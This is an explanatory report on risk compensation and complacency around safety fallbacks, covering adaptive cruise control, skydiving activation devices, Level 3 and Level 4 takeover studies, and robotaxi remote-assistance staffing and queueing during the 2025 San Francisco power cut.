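Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to keep a set time gap behind the car in front. It takes over part of the job of watching that car, so a test of it resembles a test of help requests more closely than a study of brakes does.

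Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had 18 drivers follow another car around a 6.9 km closed track. Each drove without cruise control, with it set to a short gap, and with it set to a long gap. They had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front, and braking also overrode the cruise control. Vrolix reports that with the system on, drivers reacted more slowly, reacted within a safe time about 33% less often, and kept to their lane less well. Reactions slowed most in drivers who scored high on "sensation seeking", an appetite for novel and intense experiences.

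The slower reactions could indicate either compensation or complacency. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the researchers didn't vary how well the system would cope if the driver missed the signal.

Drivers have relied on cruise control even where it couldn't help them. In a simulator study by Nilsson (1995), drivers came upon a stationary queue of traffic that the system could not handle. Those using cruise control braked too late and crashed more often than those without it, even though they had been told about its limits.

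Some studies of driving with cruise control find that people leave shorter gaps, some find longer gaps and some find no change. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers left shorter gaps after a period of automated driving than before it, and seemed unaware of the change. If so, they are unlikely to have weighed up the risk of following more closely.

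### The skydiver's automatic activation device

A skydiver's automatic activation device is more like a safe stop than a brake or a seat belt is, because it acts only when the person has not. The skydiver is supposed to open the main parachute by hand. The device measures height and speed, and is commonly set to open the reserve parachute at about 225 metres if the skydiver is still falling faster than 35 metres per second. Someone falling at 55 metres per second would otherwise hit the ground about four seconds later.

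Reliable electronic versions spread during the 1990s. In the United States, deaths from opening no parachute, or opening one too low, became less common, while deaths under a properly opened parachute became more common. Many skydivers saw this as risk homeostasis. A well-known saying by the equipment designer Bill Booth holds that as gear becomes safer, skydivers take more chances, so the death rate stays the same.

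The device does nothing to soften a bad landing under a good parachute, so compensation could explain the extra landing deaths only indirectly, if skydivers felt safer overall and took new risks while landing. A skydiver who relied on the device directly might pull too late or lose track of height, which would lead to more activations and, when a device failed, more no-pull deaths.

A simpler explanation is that smaller, faster parachutes became popular in the same years. A sharp turn close to the ground under one of them can kill an experienced skydiver, so they would have caused more landing deaths even if nobody had owned an activation device. Feeling protected may have encouraged some people to buy them, but yearly death counts can't show that, because the two kinds of equipment spread together. Comparing skydivers with and without the device on the same kind of parachute would help,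 although more cautious skydivers might be the first to buy the device, as Winston and colleagues found with car owners.

Percentages can mislead here too. If no-pull deaths fall from 12 a year to 4 while landing deaths stay at 10, the share of these deaths that happen on landing rises from 45% to 71%.

Skydivers also take risks for reasons that don't depend on equipment. Those interviewed for *Experiences of Injuries and Injury Reporting among Swedish Skydivers* regarded the chance of injury as part of the sport, to be weighed against the enjoyment. They said they backed off when they came too close to danger, but also that they improved by testing their limits. Someone who thinks this way may move to a faster parachute whether or not they have an activation device.

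American skydiving deaths have fallen well below their 1990s level as activation devices have become standard equipment, which is evidence against the idea that riskier behavior fully cancels the devices' benefit. Deaths did shift from one part of the jump to another, and compensation may have contributed. The evidence for this is much weaker than in the taxi trial, where researchers assigned the equipment and watched what people did.

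Skydivers also have little to gain from relying on the device to open a parachute. Pulling a handle takes about a second, and if they don't pull it, they fall until they are seconds from the ground. A driver who ignores a takeover request may avoid several minutes of attentive driving and expects the car to stop gently. Drivers might therefore rely on their systems even if skydivers never deliberately rely on their device.

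### Checking after a robot

People can become less attentive when they work with a dependable partner, even when nothing will catch their own mistakes. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

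Both groups looked over almost all of each board and took their time, but those working with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. This resembles complacency more than risk compensation, since no fallback would correct a defect that both the person and the robot had missed.

People working alone missed 16% of the five defects, and those working after the robot missed 34%. A designer who tested inspectors working alone and assumed they would do as well after the robot would underestimate by about half how many of its mistakes got through. Measuring how long inspectors looked would not have revealed the problem.

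### When people compensate

In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund reviewed this literature for people who work in injury prevention. Vrolix summarizes Hedlund as saying that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. The first two conditions overlap, because people have to feel safer or find the task easier before they have anything to respond to.

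Antilock brakes in a taxi meet all the conditions because the driver feels them working, can earn more by driving faster, and chooses the speed. A seat belt gives less feedback because it helps only in a crash. Lund and O'Neill (1986) argued that people therefore compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries. Airbags, which reduce injuries rather than prevent crashes, are a difficult case for this rule because some studies of insurance claims found that injury claims rose in models newly fitted with them, though the results varied from year to year.

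There is some evidence that people can compensate for protection without noticing it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task in which a helmet could not protect them. For a device that people use every day, this single laboratory result is a weak reason to drop the condition that they notice the protection.

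Applied to the three systems with a safe fallback, the conditions give different answers.

| System | Does the person notice the fallback? | What do they gain by not answering? | How free are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car | After a safe stop, or if the carmaker advertises it | A little more time for something else, at the price of a stopped car | Free to ignore the request, but the car closes films and emails |
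| Robotaxi | Yes, if staff see stopped cars come to no harm | Time for other requests, or a rest | Depends on how closely the employer monitors them |
| Coding agent | Yes, whenever it waits | Uninterrupted time, at the price of an idle agent | Almost completely free |

On these grounds, coding agents should produce the most deliberate delay. Most Level 3 drivers may never have seen a safe stop, so their behavior could change after the first harmless one. A manufacturer that tests only new owners would miss that change. Elvik adds that people compensate more for measures with larger effects, so improving a fallback can also make people compensate more for it.

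The studies support starting from the assumption that risk compensation will offset part of the safety gain. Seat belts still saved lives inside cars after any change in driving, and estimates of the harm to other people range from undetectable to a substantial share of the gain. The strongest evidence for a full offset is the taxi trial, which involved a device that let drivers go faster at the same risk. A safe stop similarly frees some of the driver's attention, so a designer can't rule out a large offset.

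As the model showed, harm can fall even while people answer fewer requests. The car studies mostly counted crashes and deaths, so a designer can't use them to predict how many people will still answer.

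## Reading the evidence from drivers whose cars can stop by themselves

In a few experiments, drivers have received takeover requests in cars that could stop safely even if they didn't respond. These experiments are small and most took place in simulators, but they are much more relevant to risk compensation in such cars than studies of brakes, seat belts and parachutes, because those devices don't issue requests for help.

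### Comparing Level 3 and Level 4 drivers

In *Repeated usage of a motorway automated driving function* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2021), 61 drivers used an automated motorway system in a simulator over six sessions. About half had a Level 3 system and the rest a Level 4 system. They could switch it on and off as they pleased and do other things while the car drove.

Most changes over the six sessions, including those in drivers' opinions of the system and in how they divided their attention, were similar at both levels, although the Level 4 system got better ratings. However, Wörle (2021), in *Driving simulator study on long-term effects on user acceptance and behavioural adaptation*, reports that reaction times to takeover requests grew longer with use only in the Level 4 group. The quality of the takeovers did not change.

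Risk compensation predicts this pattern, whereas complacency and habituation should have slowed the Level 3 drivers too. But drivers had a higher opinion of the Level 4 system, so complacency may still have contributed.

Sleep could also have contributed. The researchers expected some of the Level 4 drivers to nap, and people who have just woken up need longer to take the wheel.

### What the Level 3 drivers did

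*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020) describes a Level 3 group in more detail. Thirty-one people drove on six different days, for about eight hours in all. The simulated car could travel at up to 130 km/h and change lanes by itself. It alerted drivers to take over before exits, junctions, roadworks, heavy rain and stretches with poor lane markings, and gave them 15 seconds to do so.

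The drivers in the 2020 paper are probably the same people as the Level 3 half of the 2021 experiment, since the research group, the number of drivers and the six sessions all match. The 2020 paper therefore adds detail about those drivers but does not independently confirm the result.

Over the sessions, the drivers paid less attention to the road, but they answered requests as quickly at the end as at the beginning.

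| Level 3 drivers | First session | Sixth session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of automated driving time spent on other activities | 68% | about 80% |
| Share spent on activities that occupied the hands | 32% | 63% |
| Share spent looking at the road | 30% | 20% |
| Time from request to eyes on the road | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Time from request to taking control | 3–4 seconds | 3–4 seconds |

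Drivers took control somewhat more slowly in the second session, but the delay did not last. The figures come from the four shorter drives, of about half an hour, because the researchers had designed the other two to make people tired.

Some quick responses were poor. Raters who watched the videos found driving errors in 56–69% of takeovers, depending on the session. Most involved imprecise steering, such as crossing a lane marking, and drivers also often forgot to indicate. Only one takeover became critical.

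Drivers also often took over before the car alerted them to, and many used the navigation system's announcement of an exit or junction as their cue. A driver who was relying on the safe stop would have no reason to take over early.

The researchers suggest that reaction times may have stayed steady because the drivers met too few takeover requests for their behavior to change, or because the situation left them little choice about when to react. The four shorter drives contained a total of 14 planned takeover situations per person. A commuter using such a car both ways would meet that many motorway exits in seven working days.

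### A safe stop that drivers may not have known about

The Level 3 car in the 2020 study also came to a safe stop if the driver did not take over, although the researchers note that Level 3 systems are not required to. This complicates the comparison with Level 4 because, if both cars stopped safely, the two groups differed more in what they thought they had to do than in what the car would do.

The experimenters told the Level 3 drivers, in the words of the German Road Traffic Act, that they could turn their attention away from traffic but had to stay alert enough to take over. They also told the drivers that they were responsible for the driving once the car issued a takeover request. The instructions described in the paper do not mention the safe stop, and a driver who always took over in time would never have seen one.

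A Level 4 driver who finishes reading a paragraph before reaching for the wheel is using the car as intended. The slower reactions at Level 4 may therefore come from people learning that they don't have to respond to a request to take over, rather than from the improved fallback itself.

These explanations lead to different design decisions. If the Level 4 drivers responded more slowly because they had no duty to respond, a manufacturer could give a Level 3 car a much better safe stop with little loss of driver attention, as long as it still told drivers they must respond. If they responded more slowly because they trusted the car to stop safely, the better stop would slow Level 3 drivers' responses too, even if they were told they must respond. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving every driver the same instructions about their duty to respond and telling only half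 of them about the safe stop.

Slower reactions are also not harmful in themselves. At 120 km/h, the simulated car covers about 500 metres in 15 seconds. A driver who takes control after four seconds has used about 130 of those metres. A driver who takes eight seconds still has seven seconds left, and could have spent the extra time checking the mirrors. Takeovers at Level 4 got neither better nor worse as reactions slowed, so there is no sign that the drivers used the time this way.

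The reaction times in the 2020 study also leave out the most important case, because they cover only requests after which the driver took control. Suppose drivers answer all of 100 requests in the first session, after an average of 3.5 seconds, but by the sixth session they let 20 requests run out and answer the other 80 as quickly as before. The average is still 3.5 seconds, but the response rate has fallen to 80%. If the drivers who stopped answering were the slow ones, the average would get shorter. Steady reaction times are therefore good evidence that the drivers who answered did not slow down, but weak evidence that as many drivers answered.

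### Drivers who fell asleep

The same research program produced an unplanned result about drivers who could not respond immediately. In *Misuse or abuse of automation*, Wörle and Metz (2023) studied 30 drivers of the Level 3 system. These are probably the same drivers as in the 2020 paper, since both groups came from a sample of 31 people with an average age of 37.

After the first drive, 17 of the 30 said that they would sleep at least very occasionally if they owned such a car. After the sixth drive, 15 said so. Thirteen gave this answer both times, so it was not just a reaction to the car's novelty.

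Brain-wave recordings showed that 14 of the 30 participants fell asleep in the simulator during at least one of the two dull drives, including 12 of the 17 who had said they would sleep but only 2 of the other 13. The experiment made sleep likely, because one of these drives started at six in the morning and participants were allowed at most four hours of sleep beforehand.

Of the 17 drivers willing to sleep, 11 knew that it was forbidden, three thought that it was allowed and three were unsure, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain much of their willingness. Involuntary drowsiness is part of the explanation, but these drivers didn't find automated driving more tiring than the others did. They trusted the system more and felt less need to watch it. On the first drive they looked at the road for a median of 19% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

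On the drive after the short night, many requests reached people who were asleep.

| Reason for the request | Asleep, among drivers willing to sleep | Asleep, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 6 of 17 | 1 of 13 |
| Heavy rain | 11 of 16 | 2 of 12 |
| Motorway exit | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

In the rain, 13 takeover requests reached a sleeping driver, and each time the driver woke up and took control. Drivers who had said they would sleep also did slightly better. Half of their takeovers in the rain contained driving errors, compared with two thirds in the other group. Wörle and Metz suggest that these drivers' confidence might be justified. One of them was a paramedic who was used to being woken for emergencies.

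The numbers are too small to support much of this. Among the willing drivers, those who were asleep when the request came made fewer errors than those who were awake, which is unlikely to hold in general. The advantage also disappears at the motorway exit, where all 15 rated takeovers by willing drivers contained errors, compared with 10 of 12 in the other group. Across both situations, the error rate was about 75% in each group. Earlier experiments by the same researchers found that people woken from stable sleep took over considerably worse, and Wörle and Metz warn against concluding that some people can safely sleep.

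### Did the safe stop encourage them to sleep?

Wörle and Metz interviewed 22 of the drivers, and seven said they would sleep in a real car. That is a smaller share than in the questionnaire, perhaps because people find it harder to admit to a forbidden plan face to face. Some wanted the free time. Others would sleep once they trusted the system, or on a familiar route where they had never received a takeover request.

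The safe stop is not among the quoted reasons. A driver who sleeps because the car has never asked for help shows complacency rather than risk compensation.

A safe stop could still affect whether drivers sleep. Judging by the instructions, these drivers may not have known that the car could make one. Two of those who refused to sleep gave reasons that a better fallback would weaken. One was afraid of missing a takeover request, and the other could imagine sleeping in a fully autonomous car but not in one that required the driver to intervene. At least one of them might change their mind if a carmaker told them that the car would always stop safely on the shoulder.

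The interviews also suggest that eight hours in a simulator is too short to show how drivers will eventually behave. Some drivers said they would not sleep at first but would later on. One undecided driver thought it might happen after six months or a year, with a passenger in the car who could raise the alarm. In a model of adaptation to driver assistance that the researchers use, drivers are still adjusting after one or two years.

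### Drivers who stepped in

However, Karakaya and Bengler found that more than half of the drivers in their study intervened during a safe stop. These drivers were clearly unwilling to leave everything to the fallback, since they intervened while the car was already dealing with the problem.

This result is less reassuring than it seems. Nearly half of the drivers may have let the car come to a complete stop, which is a large share if it stops in a motorway lane. Those who intervened may have done so after the time budget ran out, looking up only because the car was braking. They would then be taking over while the car slows down and other drivers react to it, perhaps without knowing why the stop began.

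Drivers also have a practical reason to intervene, since taking over while the car is stopping avoids a standstill and a restart. This incentive would disappear if the car could continue the journey by itself.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested drivers in real cars to see how the timing of a request to take over affects the response (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*). The vehicle in front changed lanes and exposed a conflict ahead. Every participant avoided a crash, and those who received an early request responded earliest. The researchers did not find the severe delays that simulator experiments had led them to fear.

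In another test-track experiment, drivers approached roadworks after a short or a long period of automated driving. All of them switched the automation off well before the roadworks, and none crashed. They started steering at least as early as when driving manually, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder after automated driving.

The results were very different in a companion study of supervised automation (as at Level 2), listed in Pipkorn (2021). Without a takeover request, drivers with high trust in the system responded late or not at all.

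The main difference between these studies was in the cars rather than the drivers. When a car issued a takeover request, even distracted drivers knew it was time to act. Without one, drivers had to notice the danger themselves, and those who trusted the car most were the least likely to do so. This complacency did not involve a fallback. The results suggest that a car with a dependable takeover request can tolerate much more inattention than a car that relies on its driver to watch.

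The Chalmers experiments provide less evidence about compensation. They showed that drivers can respond to a request in time on a test track, with researchers waiting for the result. They did not vary how safe it was to ignore the request or follow the same drivers for months. Even if all 30 drivers in a study of ordinary size respond, the true share who would fail to respond could still be nearly 10%.

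### What a simulator leaves out

Failing to take over in a simulator puts nobody in danger, which should make people more careless than they would be on a motorway. Wörle and Metz therefore put more weight on what the drivers said they would do in a real car than on how many slept in the simulator.

But a simulator also removes some of the temptation to ignore a request. Participants have no urgent message from their boss to finish, they know someone is watching, and they have agreed to follow instructions. These conditions should make them more conscientious than they would be after six months alone in their own car. Since the biases work in opposite directions, a response rate from a simulator may be too high or too low for real roads.

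Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy. The Level 3 and Level 4 drivers used the same kind of simulator and neither group could be hurt, so the artificial setting does not easily explain why only one group slowed down. It could still exaggerate or understate the difference.

Many simulator studies also present requests too close together. In *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a British study, 97 people completed eight trials each in simulators at two universities. In its roadworks scenario, a sign prompted the takeover request after only two to four minutes of driving. This design can test whether people understand a request and how they take over, but it can't test complacency well because participants don't have time to forget that a request is coming.

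The German experiments also used unusually reliable automation that made no mistakes, and the researchers deliberately avoided critical situations. Drivers in the 2020 study rated only seven of 433 takeover situations as dangerous, and in four of those they had taken control before the car prompted them to. The drivers therefore had almost no bad experiences to correct their growing trust. A frightening takeover might have made them more alert or led them to stop using the system.

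Some findings carry over to real vehicles. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, brings together eight studies from L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars. Three followed people over repeated use, one in a simulator, one in pilot tests on the road, and one in a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which only appears to drive itself. Overall, drivers got used to the automation and came to trust it more. Drivers have also fallen asleep outside simulators. Wörle and Metz cite a 2004 experiment in which 8 of 30 drivers fell asleep while using a Level 3 system on a test track.

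Drivers in real traffic can also be slow to resume watching the road normally, a delay that reaction times don't measure. Chalmers reports that in an experiment on a public motorway near Gothenburg, drivers needed 15 seconds after a takeover request before they looked at the road ahead about as much as they did in manual driving. Many may first have looked at the instrument panel, where the message was, instead of at the traffic.

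A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still be working out what the traffic is doing ten seconds later. Pipkorn, who ran the experiment, recommends that the automation stay responsible for safety at least until the driver switches it off, and preferably for some time afterwards. This would protect drivers whether they respond promptly or late, but it would also give them one more reason not to hurry.

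### What is known from cars on sale

The best evidence would show how owners responded to real takeover requests over a year of using a Level 3 car. In 2023, Wörle and Metz wrote that no real-life data on Level 3 use were available because so few ordinary drivers had these systems.

Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020) studied 50 people who used a Level 2 system for 12 months. In 57% of the safety-critical events while the system was on, the driver had misused it, for example by taking their hands off the wheel or using it away from highways. The figure doesn't show that misuse caused these events. If drivers also misused the system during 57% of uneventful driving, misuse would not have raised the risk.

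Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of a Level 2 system. Twenty-one said they had tricked the car so that they could take their hands off the wheel, for instance by hanging a weight on it. Forty-eight had used the system in conditions it was not designed for. The interviewees are unlikely to be typical, since they drove a test version of Tesla's software.

Studies of Level 2 drivers are useful mainly as a baseline. These drivers have no assurance that the car will cope if they stop watching, yet some go to considerable trouble to avoid supervising it. If Level 3 owners ignored a tenth of their cars' requests to take over, researchers could not attribute all of that to the safe stop. To isolate its effect, they would need to compare cars with different fallbacks, or the same cars before and after an update that improved the stop.

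Findings about Level 2 drivers don't automatically apply to Level 3, however. Level 3 drivers have less to gain from breaking the rules, because they are already allowed to do most of what Level 2 drivers want to do. The main exception is sleep, which the people in the simulator still wanted.

Drivers appear more cautious in the limited evidence from Level 3 lane-keeping systems. Experts who used one for short periods generally kept watching the road and stayed physically ready to drive, and they sometimes stepped in to keep traffic flowing. We can't infer from this how owners will behave once the system has become routine. The simulator drivers watched the road most closely on their first day, and experts know better than most people how such a system can fail.

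Owners with long experience of Level 3 systems may remain scarce now that some manufacturers have paused theirs. Volvo considered skipping Level 3 in 2017 but announced a Level 3 system in 2022. Wörle and Metz say one could even argue for keeping Level 3 cars off public roads. They think it may be a design error to encourage drivers to relax and then rely on them in a critical situation.

That objection is weaker when a car's safe stop works well. If the car can protect everyone while its driver is asleep, a sleeping driver causes delays and obstruction but is no longer a grave danger. Such a car is close to Level 4, though. A manufacturer that still calls it Level 3 is asking drivers to stay awake for a duty they may see little reason to perform. The slower reactions in the Level 4 group are the best available hint of how those drivers will behave.

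## Counting the costs of robotaxis that stop and wait for remote help

Employees who answer robotaxis' help requests can't easily ignore them, because software assigns each request and records the outcome. But the company decides how many employees are on duty, and so how long cars wait when many need help at once. If safe stops lead to less care in this industry, companies are more likely to have too few people on duty than individual employees are to become careless.

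### From the stop to moving again

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Most described an arrangement like the one at the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), where remote staff only advise and the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

Motional, which develops robotaxis, gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point:

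1. The car stops and sends a help request, with information about the scene and a plan for getting past.
2. An employee approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.
3. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear.
4. If the employee can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send somebody to it.

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, a car's request for help goes to an available employee certified to answer that type of question. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before the reply arrives. A low response rate would be hard to interpret because many unanswered requests no longer need an answer.

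Remote staff can rarely drive a stuck car away. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort. Otherwise, somebody has to go to the car. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car, it may release control so the firefighters can move it.

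Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A company that hurried its remote staff might shorten the waits but cause more mistakes. Waymo measures both the accuracy and speed of its employees' answers.

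### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

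Waymo didn't immediately release figures for the stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help.

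That is about two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car really needed the help it received. A stop had to last at least two minutes to be counted, so the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. The true total could be much higher, but Waymo hasn't published how long each stop lasted.

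Waymo's filing and the city's records together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to a depot because its own facilities have lost power |
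| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above their usual level and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city dispatches firefighters to another fire and tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
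| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already on the street still had to park or return to a depot.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, which would be at most about 64 stops, someone had to move the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city recorded first responders moving a robotaxi at least four times, so Waymo's count may be incomplete.

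### Who pays for the wait

Passengers in a stopped car can wait or get out and walk. Waymo advises them to stay seated with their seat belts on but lets them decide. Many of the other costs fall on people who did not choose to use a robotaxi. These are the external costs that the earlier model added to each stop.

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. If forty people were on board, they lost about 27 hours in total. A quarter of the reports mentioned several robotaxis at once. A resident interviewed by Fortune (2025) saw five crowding the junction outside his apartment.

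Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, also had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes, took two hours and 36 minutes in all, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

SFMTA warns that these records don't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut. The records probably also leave out some incidents, because city staff prioritized running services over writing reports.

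The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

Nobody outside the companies and the regulator can say how common such cases are. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did not require detailed reports of stopped robotaxis until it adopted new rules in November 2024. Companies now submit these reports, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the data in its quarterly reports, and San Francisco has no access to the details.

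### When a stop is worth its cost

Operators justify stopping by arguing that a wrong guess at a junction can kill somebody, whereas a wait usually only delays people. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if remote staff never reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox argues that its staff don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, because its robotaxis can stop safely by themselves. Stopping also means remote staff don't have to judge an unfamiliar scene in a second or two, when they would be most likely to make a mistake.

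The argument for waiting for remote confirmation is strong when the wait is short but weakens as the wait gets longer. Suppose that confirmation from a remote employee prevents one crash in every 100,000 crossings, and that a crash is as bad as 200,000 minutes of delay. Each confirmation then justifies up to two minutes of delay, including the time that everyone behind the car loses. With these invented numbers, the car should wait for confirmation if it takes ten seconds, but not if it takes ten minutes.

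Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has since added a way to mark areas without power, so that cars there can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively and request confirmation less often. It also says it is now better able to staff major incidents.

Fewer requests shorten the queue but also reduce the number of human checks. The 7,000 crossings give some reassurance, but even if none of them ended in a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings. And because an unknown number of the cars had waited for confirmation, the crossings don't show how safe the cars are without it.

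The operators' argument also holds only if the stop itself is safe. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a crash.

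Pulling over is often the better fallback because it clears the lane, and it would have helped during the power cut. But in the Cruise case, the car should have stayed still. No single maneuver is safe everywhere, and the car may have to choose one just when it has misunderstood the situation. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff, so the software has to recognize when moving would be dangerous.

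Faster remote help might not have prevented the injury, because the car acted without waiting for an answer. A company would miss this kind of failure if it tested its fallback only by leaving requests unanswered on a clear road.

### How many people are on duty

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many people to employ. Waymo bases its staffing on past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. Its letter says that about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars. (KQED gives 70 as the number Waymo employs, which would mean far fewer on each shift.)

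| Company | Remote staff on duty | One-way signal delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the tool used only in training |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |
| Motional | Not published | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back | No |
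| May Mobility | Not published | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Nuro | Not published | 200 milliseconds | No |

Markey's office objects that half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, where signals take longer to arrive. The extra tenth of a second could matter if a scene changes quickly, but it can't explain the two-minute stops in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for a person to become free.

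The long waits are surprising. If each request takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour. If no other city needed help, each of the 829 cars would have had to ask about ten times an hour to keep all 70 people busy. Perhaps the requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some employees were certified to answer them. Fewer people may also have been on duty in December than in February, when Waymo wrote its letter.

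How long robotaxis wait for help depends on staffing. Suppose a company receives 60 requests an hour at random times, and each takes three minutes on average. One employee can answer 20 an hour. Three would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing, so the company needs at least four.

The Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, gives the mean wait as

P / (20n − 60) hours

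where n is the number of staff and P is the probability that they are all busy when a request arrives. An average of three employees are busy, so

P = T / (1 + 3 + 3²/2! + … + 3ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + T), with T = (3ⁿ/n!) × n/(n − 3)

With five staff, T is 5.06 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 16.4, so P is about 0.24. Dividing P by the spare capacity of 40 requests an hour gives a mean wait of about 21 seconds.

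| Staff | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 92 seconds |
| 5 | 24% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 10% | 6 seconds |
| 7 | 4% | under 2 seconds |

Losing one of five employees more than quadruples the wait, but a surge in requests lengthens it far more. If requests triple to 180 an hour, five people can answer only 100, and the backlog grows by 80 every hour. A car that asks for help after an hour of the surge will wait about 48 minutes. If requests then fall back to 60 an hour, the backlog takes another two hours to clear, and the average wait over the three hours is about 24 minutes.

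With twelve people on duty, the mean wait during the surge would be only 16 seconds. But the formula assumes that requests are independent, whereas a power cut makes many cars request help at once, and a car waiting at a junction can obstruct others, which may then request help too. On the other hand, real cars resolve many of their problems before anyone responds, which shortens the queue.

### Thin staffing or poor planning?

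A company may hire fewer people because its cars stop safely. In the queue example, suppose an employee costs $30 an hour, and each minute a car waits costs the company $0.30 and other people $0.50. A fifth employee would save about 70 minutes of waiting every hour. This would save the company about $21, which is less than the employee costs, so it stays with four. But the total saving, including other people's, would be about $56, so the company should hire the fifth.

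If stopped cars were often hit from behind, each minute of waiting might cost the company $10 instead, and employing seven people would be cheapest. Making the stops safe would reduce the cheapest number to four and lengthen the average wait from under two seconds to 92 seconds. This would be risk compensation by the company, and it could happen even if every employee answered as fast as possible.

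But a company that can't handle a surge isn't necessarily engaging in risk compensation. Keeping twelve people on duty all year instead of five would cost about $1.8 million more. Each one-hour surge in the example causes about 120 hours of waiting, worth $5,760 at $0.80 a minute, so the extra staff would cover their cost only if there were about 320 such surges a year. A delayed ambulance could cost far more than the example assumes, but even then it may be cheaper to keep people on call, take cars off the road early, or reduce unnecessary requests for help.

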